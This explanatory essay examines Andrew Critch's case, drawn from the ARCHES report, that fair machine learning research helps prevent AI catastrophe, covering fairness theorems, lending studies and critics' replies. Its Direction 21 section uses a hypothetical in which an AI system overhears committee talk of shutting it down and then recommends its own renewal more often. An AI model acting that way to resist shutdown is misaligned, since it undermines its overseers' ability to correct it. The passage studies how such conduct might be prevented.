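# Andrew Critch's case that fair machine learning research helps prevent AI catastrophe

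## Fair machine learning and the ARCHES report, to June 2020

Machine learning systems help banks decide on loans and courts decide on bail. Fair machine learning (fair ML) research tries to define fairness for automated decisions like these and to build systems that satisfy the definitions. Most of this work concerns present harms, such as a tool that wrongly marks a defendant as dangerous. In a November 2020 post, Andrew Critch argued that the field also helps to prevent human extinction through AI. He gave fairness research a score and listed four reasons for valuing it. He wrote that he had formed his views mostly by writing an earlier report with David Krueger.

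The ARCHES report is Critch and Krueger's *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020). At the time, Critch worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, and Krueger worked at Mila, a machine learning institute at the Université de Montréal.

AI existential safety means preventing AI from posing risks at least as grave as human extinction. ARCHES considers only extinction, since it is fairly concrete and almost everyone agrees that it would be bad. The report describes twenty-nine research directions that might make extinction less likely, lists possible harmful side effects of each, and declines to rank the directions. Fairness is not one of the twenty-nine, but it comes up indirectly in two ways. Understanding either requires knowing what fairness researchers had worked out by then.

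### Three definitions of fairness

A classifier sorts people into two categories, such as likely and unlikely to repay a loan. Researchers check whether it treats two groups fairly by comparing its answers with the truth, and they have proposed many ways to do this.

The simplest fairness criterion is equal selection rates, also known as demographic parity or statistical parity, which requires the classifier to flag the same share of each group. Equal error rates, or equalized odds, requires the classifier to flag the same share of each group among people who have the trait, and likewise among people who lack it. Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed this criterion in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016). Equal precision, or predictive parity, requires that the same share of flagged people in each group have the trait.

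All of these have some appeal. A judge would like "high risk" to mean the same thing for every defendant, which is a matter of precision. Error rates matter more to a defendant who would never reoffend and worries about being labeled high risk anyway.

Suppose group A and group B each have 100 people, and 50 people in group A and 20 in group B have the trait. In both groups, a classifier correctly flags 80% of the people who have the trait and wrongly flags 20% of those who don't.

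| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with the trait | 50 | 20 |
| Correct flags (80% of those people) | 40 | 16 |
| Wrong flags (20% of everyone else) | 10 | 16 |
| All flags | 50 | 32 |
| Precision | 80% | 50% |

The error rates match exactly, but the classifier fails both other definitions of fairness. It flags half of group A and under a third of group B, and its flags in group B are right only half the time. This happens without any bug, because group B has more people whom the classifier can flag wrongly (80, against 50 in group A) and fewer whom it can flag rightly.

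A designer can raise the precision in group B to match group A, but the false positive rates will still differ. If the classifier wrongly flags only 4 people in B, precision there rises to 16 out of 20, or 80%. The false positive rate is then 5% in B and still 20% in A, so a person without the trait is four times as likely to be flagged in A as in B. Equal selection rates would require more errors, because to flag 50 people in B, the classifier must include at least 30 who lack the trait. A classifier that made no mistakes would flag 50 people in A and 20 in B. Dwork and colleagues, in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), also give examples in which selection rates are equal, a condition called statistical parity, but the outcome for an individual is still blatantly unfair. They propose instead that similar individuals should get similar treatment, which requires an agreed measure of similarity.

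Alexandra Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) contains the equation behind the table. Write p for the share of a group that has the trait, PPV for precision, and FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates. Then

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same precision and the same false negative rate but a different p, their false positive rates have to differ.

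Chouldechova was writing about COMPAS, a tool that many American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news site ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Defenders of the tool answered that a given score meant the same risk for both groups. The dispute jump-started the field, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*. Both sides had their statistics right. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If precision and false negative rates are equal for both groups, that difference alone makes the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants.

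Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) prove the general result in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. It concerns scores that express a probability, rather than the yes-or-no answers in the table. They set three conditions. The first is calibration within groups, which means, for example, that about 30% of the people in each group who get a score of 0.3 should have the trait. The second is that people who have the trait get the same average score in both groups, and the third is the same requirement for people who lack it. A scoring method can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or if the trait is equally common in the two groups. A method can almost meet them only in a situation close to one of those two exceptions. The proof doesn't depend on where the scores come from, so it applies to a panel of human judges as well as to an algorithm.

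Some scholars doubt that any of this measures fairness. Green and Hu, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, object that calling a clash of statistics an impossibility of fairness is "mistaking the map for the territory". Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, argues that the statistical properties of algorithms are at best hazily connected to what happens to people. I think the objection has force against anyone who treats a formula as the whole of justice. But the theorem still means that if a bank, its customers and a regulator each insist on a different definition of fairness, better engineering will usually not satisfy all of them, and somebody has to choose. Critch and Krueger are also interested in systems that serve several parties, on a much larger scale.

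### From one user to many

Critch and Krueger treat the use of AI as delegation, in which people hand a task to one or more AI systems. They label each case first by whether it has one or several human stakeholders, then by whether it has one or several AI systems. A stakeholder is a person or institution that a system acts for, or that shares in overseeing it. One stakeholder with one system is single/single delegation, one stakeholder with several systems is single/multi, several stakeholders sharing one system is multi/single, and several stakeholders with several systems is multi/multi. A company can count as a single stakeholder if it is united enough for the system to treat it like one person. They say that identifying when this is the case is an open research question.

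ARCHES uses the word "delegation" instead of the more usual "alignment" because what it means for a system to be aligned is at least somewhat clear with one person, but much less clear as the number of people grows and they disagree. The report therefore defines misalignment in terms of human survival. It calls an AI technology prepotent if the technology would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has and no group of humans could stop it, and it calls a prepotent technology misaligned if humanity could not survive it.

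ARCHES says that most technical work on catastrophic risk had concentrated on the single/single case. It argues that this is too narrow because a single/single case can become a multi/multi case quite soon, a claim it calls the multiplicity thesis. If a laboratory learns to build a powerful system that reliably does what one person wants, outsiders will want to own it or have a say in it because of what it can do. The makers may also disagree about how to use the system once it works, if they never settled the question beforehand, perhaps because they doubted that it would work. They can make money by selling copies, and rival groups that have seen what the system can do have strong reasons to build their own.

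The thesis is about incentives, and its prediction that the number of systems will grow looks to me safer than its prediction that more people will control each one. Rivals can imitate a system without asking anyone. Shared control depends more on politics and on design. Whoever controls an existing system has to agree to share control or give way to pressure, and an owner with a long lead might do neither.

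Critch and Krueger describe an optimistic view in which human institutions cope because people coordinate by non-technical means, as they have before. Scientists discovered in 1973 that CFCs damage the ozone layer, and by 1987 governments had signed the Montreal Protocol to ban their production. The Internet Engineering Task Force, a community without a formal hierarchy, created and governs the internet's basic protocols. If such efforts are a good guide, nobody urgently needs technical solutions for multi/multi delegation before very powerful systems arrive.

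The pessimistic view also has precedents. On 6 May 2010, competing firms' trading algorithms interacted to cause the stock market "flash crash". In the First World War, commanders faced machine guns and mustard gas with tactics that had not been adapted to them. Critch and Krueger also imagine that, ten years from now, half of all humans can think a thousand times faster than today. Science and diplomacy might advance rapidly, but polluting industries and attempts to seize power might speed up too. Powerful AI assistants, each working well for its own user, could unsettle society in a similar way. In a later interview with the Future of Life Institute, Critch said the most likely source of existential risk was a version of this problem, in which competition among many AI systems and their stakeholders has side effects that industry has no natural incentive to prevent.

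These precedents differ most in how much time people had to respond. Governments took fourteen years to deal with CFCs, while the flash crash was over in an afternoon. Which precedent fits AI depends largely on how quickly the systems act and spread, which ARCHES does not estimate. ARCHES declines to pick a side and instead makes the value judgement that it is wise to work on multi/multi problems in technical detail before the world is unstable enough to need the answers.

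ARCHES also describes how good research could do harm. A breakthrough in single/single delegation may lead companies to release many systems, each serving its own customer, before anyone understands how the systems will interact. Even though the research would help later researchers, the early release would hurt everyone. Society usually learns from premature releases by living through the damage, which it couldn't do if the damage were extinction.

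### Sharing control of powerful systems

If many parties will want a say in powerful AI, one response is to build systems that can give them one. ARCHES contains several objectives along these lines. The aim of Objective 7.1, "facilitating collaborative governance", is to let parties with different interests oversee a system together without great difficulty, which for Critch and Krueger means exchanging reliable information and commitments. They give three motives. The parties may want to have their different views fairly represented, to pool their knowledge, and to give enough weight to the goals they all share, such as survival, against goals that matter to only one of them.

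Only the last two motives support the existential safety argument. A committee from several institutions is less likely than a single institution to take a terrible risk by accident, because its members know more between them. It is also less likely to take one on purpose, because its members share an interest in staying alive. The list includes fair representation as something the parties may want for its own sake.

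Objective 7.2 is to avoid races by sharing control. When two teams compete to be first with a powerful system, each has a reason to move effort from safety to speed, even if both understand the danger. Part of the prize is control over how the technology is first used. If a system can take in the beliefs and values of many users, a competitor can get some of that control without winning, and so has less reason to race. However, Critch and Krueger note that the system must follow a committee's instructions well enough that the stakeholders keep cooperating rather than split off to build rival systems.

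Objective 7.3 of the ARCHES report concerns what it calls idiosyncratic risk-taking. Two groups might each be willing to expose the whole world to danger for the sake of their own political agenda, even though a catastrophe would hurt both. If both help govern the system, both will argue for public safety, and neither will care much for the other's agenda. Designers could strengthen this effect by giving every member of the governing committee the power to start a safe shutdown.

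This works best if each party can block the other. Two groups that each accept the other's gamble in return for their own could take more risks together than either would have taken alone. A veto also has drawbacks. Critch and Krueger point out that stakeholders who shut a shared system down too often make it useless, and that a malicious actor who gained control of the shutdown mechanism could threaten everyone who depends on the system.

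Critch and Krueger describe other pitfalls of collaborative governance. Institutions that depend on one another can fail together, and their operations can become entangled in unexpected ways. Collaboration can turn into collusion against the public, so companies that share control to avoid a race must still respect antitrust law. Committee members can fall into groupthink. Larger groups are also harder to coordinate, and each member may assume that someone else is watching a danger everyone knows about. Critch and Krueger don't settle when collaborative governance works better than independent governance. For lessons, they point to organisations that have run hazardous operations for long periods with few accidents, including two nuclear-powered aircraft carriers and the American air traffic control system.

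### Where fairness enters

Critch and Krueger mention fairness when they explain how existential safety relates to the problems of present-day AI. They group it with accountability and transparency as an ethical problem that many people would not count as a safety problem, because it often poses no immediate, direct risk to anyone's body or property. But if AI systems grow powerful enough to affect the whole world, ethical failures in governing them could threaten human survival, "just as present-day human institutions can present risks to public safety" when people govern them badly.

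That claim is modest because it relies on an analogy, is qualified by "could", and does not single out fairness from the two topics mentioned with it.

The other mention, in Direction 21, "Privacy for operating committees", is more technical and much stranger. The direction starts from a committee that oversees a powerful AI system and meets to discuss how the system is doing. One member comes to think the system may be misaligned and wants to propose shutting it down. If the system might find out about the proposal and make shutdown harder, and the committee might reject the proposal anyway, that member has a reason to keep quiet.

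Physical and computer security come first. But AI designers, unlike cryptographers, get to design the adversary, so they can also try to build a system that ignores the committee's private discussions even if it sees them. For this, Critch and Krueger turn to methods that fairness researchers developed to stop a system from discriminating by race or sex. Dwork and colleagues had shown how to maximise a system's usefulness subject to a fairness constraint. Hardt, Price and Srebro had shown how to correct a predictor after training. Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, had used causal models to separate acceptable from unacceptable routes of influence.

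Critch and Krueger state the requirement in words. As a condition, it reads: given the official instruction, the system's behaviour is independent of the private talk. With B for the behaviour, M for the official instruction and D for the private deliberation,

P(B | M = m, D = d) = P(B | M = m, D = d′) for every m, d and d′

Equalized odds has the same form. It requires a prediction to be independent of a person's group, given the true outcome. Here, the private talk corresponds to the group and the official instruction to the outcome.

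The words "given the official instruction" are essential because the committee talks in order to decide what to tell the system, so its talk should affect what the system does through the instruction. Kilbertus and colleagues illustrate the same structure with admissions to Berkeley. The university admitted a smaller share of women than of men, but women had applied to more competitive departments, and after adjustment for department they did slightly better than men. Kilbertus and colleagues call choice of department a resolving variable, meaning that gender may influence the decision through it without discrimination. If gender influences the decision by a path that no such variable blocks, the discrimination is unresolved. In the committee's case, the official instruction is the resolving variable, and a leak lets the talk influence the system by a path that the instruction doesn't block.

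As a hypothetical example of a violation, suppose a committee always instructs its system, in the same words, to write a report on whether to renew it for another year. The system recommends its own renewal in 60% of its reports when nothing has leaked, and in 85% when it has seen a leaked transcript of members discussing shutting it down. If nothing else differed between the two sets of reports, the leak accounts for the extra 25 percentage points. The condition requires the two rates to be equal but does not specify what they should be, so a system that recommended itself 85% of the time in both cases would satisfy it.

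Testing for this is hard. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that no criterion based only on observed data can determine in general whether a predictor shows unresolved discrimination. The committee would have a similar problem, because a decline in the system's work could both lead members to discuss shutdown and change the system's reports, even without a leak. A better test is to plant a transcript in some runs, keep everything else the same, and compare the reports.

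Doubts about whether such statistics capture fairness do not affect this example, because the committee wants the independence for its own sake. For the same reason, nobody in the example is treated more fairly. Direction 21 uses only the field's mathematics, which supports a narrower conclusion than that fairness itself protects against catastrophe.

Critch and Krueger also warn that if the system never acts on what it overhears, its overseers may not notice that it is overhearing anything. In the invented case, the jump from 60% to 85% might have alerted them, but a successful fix removes it, so they may come to believe that nothing is leaking. A malfunction or a malicious actor could later switch the safeguard off, and the system would have a large store of private information to act on. Critch and Krueger therefore want the method used alongside ordinary security and never in place of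 it.

Their next proposal, Direction 22, is to build systems that model how a committee deliberates, so that a system can fill in the details its instructions leave out, perhaps by working out what the members would have decided in a much longer meeting. The conversations that a system should ignore under Direction 21 would help it do this well. Critch and Krueger acknowledge this conflict and leave it for further research.

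## The November 2020 argument for fairness research

ARCHES did not rank research directions. Five months later, Critch (2020), in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, scored ten fields of AI research to guide students and established researchers who were thinking of changing fields to help prevent human extinction.

About half of Critch's motivation was concern that AI alignment research is inadequate for existential safety. He uses "alignment" to mean getting an AI system to do, or try to do, what a person or institution wants, and most of the research concerns one person and one system. Critch thinks this is a good first step towards understanding many people and many systems. But researchers who made AI more capable also saw their work as a step towards safe and useful products, and many in the field later decided that they had given safety and ethics too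 little thought. He thinks alignment researchers are repeating this pattern by giving too little thought to society at large.

ARCHES gives an example of a risk that a focus on single systems can miss. Critch and Krueger imagine that group A deploys a powerful system to manage machine learning projects, which lacks one ability it would need to become prepotent. Group B then publishes an open-source algorithm, and group A's system finds it and uses it to acquire the missing ability. Neither group built the prepotent system alone, and nobody tried to make it safe for humanity. Group A's original system might have served group A well.

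Critch also uses a calculation to support his case for studying the basic theory of agents. Suppose people delegate tasks to AI systems a million times, with a small chance of catastrophe each time. To be even 55% sure that all million go safely, they must be about 99.99994% sure of each one, because 0.9999994 raised to the millionth power is about 0.55. Safety on the scale of a society is therefore very demanding, but the calculation is weak evidence that alignment is the wrong focus, since making each delegation more reliable is much of what alignment researchers are trying to do.

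Critch makes the stronger claim that contributions to alignment are generally unhelpful to existential safety. He argues that progress in alignment lets companies release powerful systems sooner, which leaves less time for international treaties on their use. He regards using an aligned system to make the world safer directly as essentially a plan to take over the world. His claim depends on the argument about timing, because research can be insufficient on its own and still be necessary.

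### Governance demands

Critch thinks present-day technical research helps existential safety mainly through its effect on politics. He uses "governance demand" to mean social or political pressure for AI to produce or avoid some effect on society. His examples are demands that AI be fair, that it not degrade civic integrity, and that it not lead to human extinction. Such pressure can exist whether or not customers will pay for the result. Twitter had recently announced that it would maintain a civic integrity policy, and Critch reads the announcement as a response to the company's employees and the society around it.

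The mechanism begins when researchers anticipate a demand that will arise in the next ten to thirty years and start publishing ways to meet it. Lawmakers and professional bodies usually pass only requirements that look technically achievable, so the published methods make a requirement easier to pass. People come to expect that the demand will become a legal or professional standard, and to know that others expect this too. Critch calls this legitimizing the demand. Companies then fulfil the demand by applying the methods. The first company to do so provides further evidence that it can be done, perhaps despite protests from competitors who had called it impossible.

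The state of the research matters because companies can use ignorance as a defence. If the necessary techniques are ten years away, a large company can easily claim, sincerely or not, that nobody could satisfy the demand. That claim is harder to make if the techniques are one year away, and harder still once they exist. For example, if a legislature wanted lenders to equalize error rates between groups, the lenders might answer that they would have to rebuild their models from scratch. That answer no longer works, because in 2016 Hardt, Price and Srebro published a way to adjust a finished model.

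Critch adds that researchers should not overstate how complete their solutions are, even to help a good demand succeed, because published solutions would then stop being a reliable sign of what is feasible. In fairness research, honesty also means reporting negative results, such as the proof by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, which is on Critch's reading list, that some kinds of fairness are generally incompatible. A company would be right to object to a law that demanded incompatible kinds.

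This mechanism works best where a rule is delayed because a technique is missing. If the obstacle is cost, lobbying or disagreement about what counts as fair, a new algorithm only removes an excuse for not adopting the rule. Critch partly allows for this when he says that companies can keep denying a demand's legitimacy after a solution exists. His Twitter example shows a company yielding to pressure, but he names no research that made the policy possible. The mechanism is plausible, but the post contains no example of it working from start to finish.

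Critch connects fairness research to preventing extinction by arguing that it responds to an existing demand and thereby legitimizes AI governance in general. He reasons similarly about the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's data protection law, which he considers far from perfect but extremely valuable because lawmakers can now improve it without first debating whether to regulate technology companies' use of data at all. If fairness rules set the same kind of precedent, a regulator that later wanted to restrict dangerous systems would have a precedent to build on. But it would still need different technical tests, and companies might resist far harder when the rule threatened their most valuable products.

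### Four reasons for valuing the field

Critch gives four reasons for his hope about fairness research, though he calls it "threefold". One is that the work trains people to think about society as a whole. A fairness researcher has to take a value that exists for society's sake and express it in a form that a computer can use and most people will accept. Critch thinks this is good practice for safety problems on the same scale. The practice will reduce the risk of extinction only if researchers carry the habit over from loans and bail to systems that could endanger everyone. Critch gives no example of anyone doing this, and he acknowledges that most fairness work had been done without existential safety in mind.

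He also says that fairness research makes people more aware of the society around their inventions, and that this is gradually giving AI researchers a greater sense of civic responsibility. The argument requires that researchers who feel more responsible build or release different things as a result. Elsewhere in the post, Critch lists signs that blind faith in technology was declining, including guidance from NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, that pointed authors to writing about the possible harms of AI. These signs are evidence of a change in mood, but he does not show that fairness research caused it. Some people probably choose to study fairness because they already feel responsible.

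Critch also argues that it is unfair for a few people to endanger everyone when the rest have had no say. He hopes that attention to fairness will discourage companies from releasing powerful systems too early and from concentrating control of the world in a few hands, where a single failure could be disastrous.

This is hard to dispute as ethics, but the standard fairness criteria do not capture it. Equal selection rates, equal error rates and equal precision all compare one group with another, and extinction would affect every group alike. A project that exposed everyone on Earth to the same 5% chance of death would pass any test of equal risk, but it would be unfair because people had not consented to it. So the link between fairness research and preventing catastrophe depends on researchers and the public applying the wider idea of fairness to AI companies, and on the companies giving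 way. Critch asserts, without giving an example, that debates about fairness often lead to a more equal distribution of resources. He claims only "some hope" on early release.

ARCHES links representation to safety more concretely. Critch and Krueger discuss systems that would protect the public from global dangers, for example by watching for factories that could easily produce a destructive technology. Because whoever ran such a system could abuse it, Critch and Krueger expect strong pressure to give geopolitically diverse parties a role in governing it. If the parties could not agree on terms, the system might never get built. A fair division of control would then help humanity survive. Negotiators would have to work out that division, though, and a fairness criterion for loan decisions would not help them much.

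Critch's remaining reason is that fairness research makes AI easier to govern by narrowing the gap between what policymakers want and what technologists agree is possible. This is the best supported of his four reasons. The demand for fair AI plainly existed in 2020, researchers had published methods for meeting versions of it, and Critch explains how this research should help policymakers act on that demand. His claim that this will help with governing extinction risks is still a prediction.

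### The scores

Critch gives each field several scores out of ten. Helpfulness reflects whether what the research is likely to provide will benefit existential safety. Likely misuse lowers this score, because Critch does not assume that people will use the results only for safety. Educational value is how much a researcher who already cares about existential safety would gain from learning about the field or contributing to it. Neglect compares technical progress with what Critch thinks is needed. The figures for 2030 are forecasts.

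| Field | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect in 2015 | Neglect in 2020 | Neglect in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference learning | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Fairness | 6 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Computational social choice | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Accountability | 8 | 3 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

Critch calls the scores "entirely subjective" and says he wrote the post with essentially no deference to other researchers' judgement, so a one-point difference means little. The five-point gap between fairness and preference learning is the one that matters for his argument.

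Preference learning, a part of alignment research, is about working out what people want in a form that can guide an AI system. Critch expects companies to use it mainly to design products people will use and advertisements they will click on. Companies will pay for that work anyway, and he thinks further progress mostly speeds up their releases. Fairness research helps meet a governance demand, which the market is less likely to satisfy on its own.

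Interpretability research aims to make a system's reasoning understandable to people. Critch scores it higher than fairness because its benefits are more direct. Developers who understand their systems are less likely to misjudge them, and rival countries that can see how each other's systems work may agree on treaties more easily. Accountability research aims to make it easier to hold people and institutions responsible for what their systems do. Critch compares AI companies with drug companies, which need certification to develop synthetic viruses and must submit to outside audits. He wrote that in 2020 no comparable rules stopped a technology company from developing a dangerous algorithm in a private laboratory. He hopes that researchers who are uneasy about opaque products will come to feel the same way about opaque companies.

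Computational social choice is the study of algorithms that turn many people's preferences into one group decision. Critch ranks it above fairness because it is more mature and addresses a demand that he thinks is still to come. He expects companies that can align powerful systems with individual users to sell them widely, since they would lose money and political goodwill by hoarding them. Events would then move too fast for people to monitor, so society would need algorithms to hold other algorithms to account, and somebody would have to decide what principles those algorithms follow. Critch considers social choice the field best prepared to help with that decision, although still far from ready. He thinks it would be a terrible idea to leave such questions to future AI systems, because people would lose the ability to check the answers.

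Fairness scores lower on educational value because of the same lack of maturity. Critch says this value comes mainly from the chance to think about the points he lists under helpfulness. Two of those points, social thinking and awareness of context, are about educating researchers, so the 6 and the 5 rest partly on the same grounds.

The 2020 neglect score of 3 applies to fairness research as a whole, which was attracting a lot of excitement. Critch considers research on fairness in the service of societal-scale safety quite neglected. He wanted his readers to enter the field and take up that work, so he was arguing in part for a change in what the field studies.

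### Delayed impact

*Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018), by Liu, Dean and colleagues, studies what happens to people after a fair decision. Critch includes it on his reading list but credits it to Conitzer, Freeman and Shah. This looks like a copying slip, since he correctly lists their paper, *Fair Public Decision Making* (2016), under social choice.

Their main example is a bank that lends to two groups. Applicants with higher credit scores are more likely to repay. Repayment raises a borrower's score and default lowers it, so a loan can leave someone worse off than a refusal. The bank sets a cut-off score for each group to maximize profit, with or without the constraint of a fairness criterion. Liu and colleagues then ask whether the disadvantaged group's average score rises or falls.

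In their simulation, repayment adds 75 points and default subtracts 150. For a borrower whose chance of repaying is ρ,

expected change in score = 75ρ − 150(1 − ρ)

which is positive when ρ is above two thirds. If a default costs the bank four times what it earns from a repaid loan, the bank makes money on average only when ρ is above four fifths. Three borrowers show the difference.

| Chance of repaying | Expected change in score | Bank's expected profit (repaid loan = 1) |
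|---|---|---|
| 90% | +52.5 | +0.5 |
| 75% | +18.75 | −0.25 |
| 60% | −15 | −1 |

A bank that cares only about profit lends to the first borrower and refuses the other two. Everyone it accepts can expect a higher score, so it does no active harm, though it turns away people like the second borrower who would gain on average. If a fairness criterion makes the bank lend slightly more to the disadvantaged group, some of those people will get loans. If the criterion raises lending far enough, the bank also accepts many people like the third borrower, and the group's average score falls.

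Liu and colleagues ran the simulation on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. When a default cost the bank four times the profit on a repaid loan, requiring equal selection rates lowered the expected average score of black borrowers. They made up 18% of the modelled population, so the bank lost less by lending to more of them than by refusing many white applicants. Requiring equal true positive rates, meaning that the bank accepts the same share of each group's applicants who would repay, did not lower their score. When a default cost ten times the profit, the bank lent so cautiously that neither criterion led to harmful lending.

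No criterion is best in all circumstances. The paper proves that equal selection rates and equal true positive rates can each lead to improvement, stagnation or decline. Both criteria become more attractive if the bank underestimates the disadvantaged group's ability to repay, because the bank is then refusing too many good borrowers. The model is limited because it covers only one round of lending, measures only average scores, and assumes that a refusal leaves the applicant's score unchanged on average.

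These results complicate the governance mechanism. A bank can equalize selection rates, so researchers could honestly certify that a demand for equal rates is feasible, yet a regulator who enforced it might still hurt the people it was meant to protect. Liu and colleagues suggest maximizing the group's improvement directly, within a limit on the bank's lost profit, which requires a good model of how loans affect borrowers. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) develops a related approach that applies the fairness constraint to the later effects of a decision. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024) describes methods that estimate those effects and use them as a reward signal when choosing a classifier.

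### Fairness and shared control

Critch labels fairness research "Multi/Single", meaning that the simplest case it applies to has several people and one AI system. The label connects the field to the argument in ARCHES for letting many parties control powerful systems together. Critch does not make that connection in any of his four reasons, and he does not say that a fairness algorithm could help several parties run a shared system, so this part of the case rests largely on the label and on ARCHES.

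The lending example fits the label poorly. The bank chooses the goal, and a regulator may add a constraint, but the borrowers don't instruct the system or help oversee it. They are closer to bystanders. Critch classes research on side effects as Single/Single, even though it includes harm to people other than a system's stakeholders. By that standard, much of fairness research could also be classed as Single/Single.

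The paper he credited correctly fits his argument better. Conitzer and colleagues study groups that must decide several public issues at once, where every member's preferences count towards the result. Ideally, each of n people would get at least 1/n of the benefit they would get from deciding everything alone. No method can guarantee this, since two people who disagree about a single yes-or-no question cannot both get half of what they want. With more issues, they can trade. Suppose Ann and Ben disagree about two issues, and Ann values winning the first at 3 and the second at 1, while Ben's values are the reverse. One method the paper examines picks the outcome with the largest product of benefits. If Ann wins both issues, the product is 4 × 0 = 0. If each wins the issue they care about more, it is 3 × 3 = 9, and both get three quarters of what they could have had alone. An algorithm of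 this kind takes instructions from everyone it serves, unlike a fair lending model.

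## Replies to the argument and Critch's later statements

Most replies to Critch's post were comments on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, the linked websites about AI risk where he published it. Only a few concerned fairness directly. Daniel Filan asked whether demands such as fairness deserve to be met, Koen Holtman doubted that oversight has to wait for fairness research, and Rohin Shah and the commenter William_S argued that fairness depends on a field to which Critch had given one of his lowest scores. Most of the debate, led by Paul Christiano, was about Critch's wider claim that alignment research does little for existential safety. Those objections also affect his case for fairness, which rested partly on a comparison with alignment.

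### Unjust demands

Filan was frustrated that Critch seemed broadly in favour of whatever demands people make of AI companies. He argued that many regulations are unjust or useless. An industry can capture its regulator, which then favours established companies over newcomers. Rules may also be written by people who know little about an activity and don't care whether anyone can still do it legitimately. Filan thought most people would see either abortion rules in conservative American states or gun rules in liberal ones as an example of this.

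Filan made the same objection to Critch's praise of the European data protection law. He argued that the European Union is not the same as the people of Europe, so the law changes who controls technology companies, and he wanted to ask whether that change is good. He accepted part of the safety argument, agreeing that letting more people make demands probably helps, because nearly everyone wants to survive and outsiders may be less biased than a company's staff about how dangerous its technology is. But he thought the structure of governance mattered more than the number of people taking part.

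Critch answered that he values fairness because it is a useful demand, whether or not it is common: "When things are more fair, people fight less". He didn't much mind that researchers had not settled on the best definition of fairness, because he thought it mattered far more that technical researchers were thinking about it at all. He also agreed with Filan that safety researchers should help meet the demands that are actually legitimate.

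This reply concedes much of the post's argument, which was that fairness research helped by legitimizing AI governance in general. If only some demands deserve help, somebody has to judge each one on its merits, and a precedent for regulation is worth having only if later regulators use it well. Critch's relaxed view of definitions is also hard to reconcile with his claim that researchers help by publishing methods that a law can then require. A law on error rates needs different methods from a law on selection rates, and the lending simulations showed that the two can affect borrowers very differently. His reply attributes the benefit to researchers' attitudes instead of their methods, and he had offered less evidence about attitudes.

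The remark about fighting adds a fifth reason to the four in the post. It is plausible when people agree on what is fair, but in the COMPAS dispute they disagreed, and the statistics gave them more to argue about.

### Oversight without new algorithms

Holtman had once worked for a company that made medical equipment. Such companies must document every step of development and quality assurance, and a regulator audits the records and can keep a product off the market. In his comment to Critch, he argued that governments could impose the same rules on companies that build powerful AI systems without any technical innovation, so people who want more oversight don't have to wait for progress in interpretability, fairness or accountability research. He ranked all three lower for this reason. He ranked research on corrigibility (designing systems that let people correct them or switch them off)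 higher because he saw no low-technology substitute for it.

Critch did not reply. His own comparison with drug companies supports Holtman's view, since the certification and audit rules that Critch admired don't depend on a new algorithm. Fairness research can still give an auditor a standard to apply to the records. Suppose a lender's complete records show that it refuses 10% of the creditworthy applicants in one group and 20% in another. The auditor needs a standard to judge those figures, and under equalized odds the lender fails because the rates differ. But an auditor worried about extinction would need some other standard, such as whether the staff can shut the system down. The bias-audit laws that came later are the nearest thing to a test of Holtman's view.

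### Aligned AI in existing institutions

Christiano was first author on a 2017 paper about training AI with human preferences, which Critch had listed as an example of preference learning. He argued for alignment research on the grounds that AI systems may try to do things nobody wants, which could be very bad if they are much more competent than people. He said developers can prevent this if they can control what their systems are trying to do. Filan added that alignment could be necessary for existential safety even if it isn't sufficient. Christiano also rejected the idea that using aligned AI to make the world safer amounts to taking over the world, since an aligned system might just help people negotiate or draft agreements.

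Part of the disagreement was about how companies decide when to release products. Critch confirmed that he treats reliability as roughly the only factor. On this view, a company releases a system once it is reliable enough, so better research brings the release forward but leaves the released system about as reliable as it would have been anyway. Christiano thought that companies weigh several qualities together. Suppose a company releases a product when its scores for reliability and speed add up to 10. If research raises reliability from 4 to 6, the company can release the product at a speed of 4 instead of 6, and the public gets a slower, more reliable product.

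Neither of them offered data. Under Critch's model, progress on fairness would also bring a product's release forward if critics or courts were holding it up until it was fair enough. Critch could reply that a binding fairness standard at least ensures that the released product is fair, but a binding reliability standard would likewise ensure that it is reliable.

Christiano then asked which dangers technical research could still reduce if alignment with a single user were solved. He suggested that firms and governments could use aligned AI much as individuals would, and that systems representing different people could deal with one another through markets and democracies.

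Critch replied that giving everyone a more powerful agent doesn't automatically make society healthier, and may speed up its destruction. He wrote that a system must also fit into the society around it, which requires it to be transparent, "legibly beneficial, and legibly fair", meaning that other people can see that it is beneficial and fair. He expected that without these features, people would fight over what a system was doing and whether it was fair, and competition would intensify. He thought such systems were necessary to reduce existential risk to a tolerable level, such as below 3% or 1%.

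Game theory can make this more precise. In a delegation game, people hand their decisions to AI systems, and what each person gets depends on what all the systems do. In an invented example, two cities draw water from the same river, and each lets an AI system run its pumps. The first number in each cell is city A's benefit, and the second is city B's.

| | B's system holds back | B's system pumps hard |
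|---|---|---|
| A's system holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A's system pumps hard | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If each system is perfectly aligned with its own city, both will pump hard, because doing so gains a system's own city one extra unit whatever the other system does. The cities then get 2 units in total instead of 6. The ability to cooperate isn't enough either. Two systems that kept every bargain but whose only goal was to generate electricity might agree to send the water through turbines and leave both cities without water.

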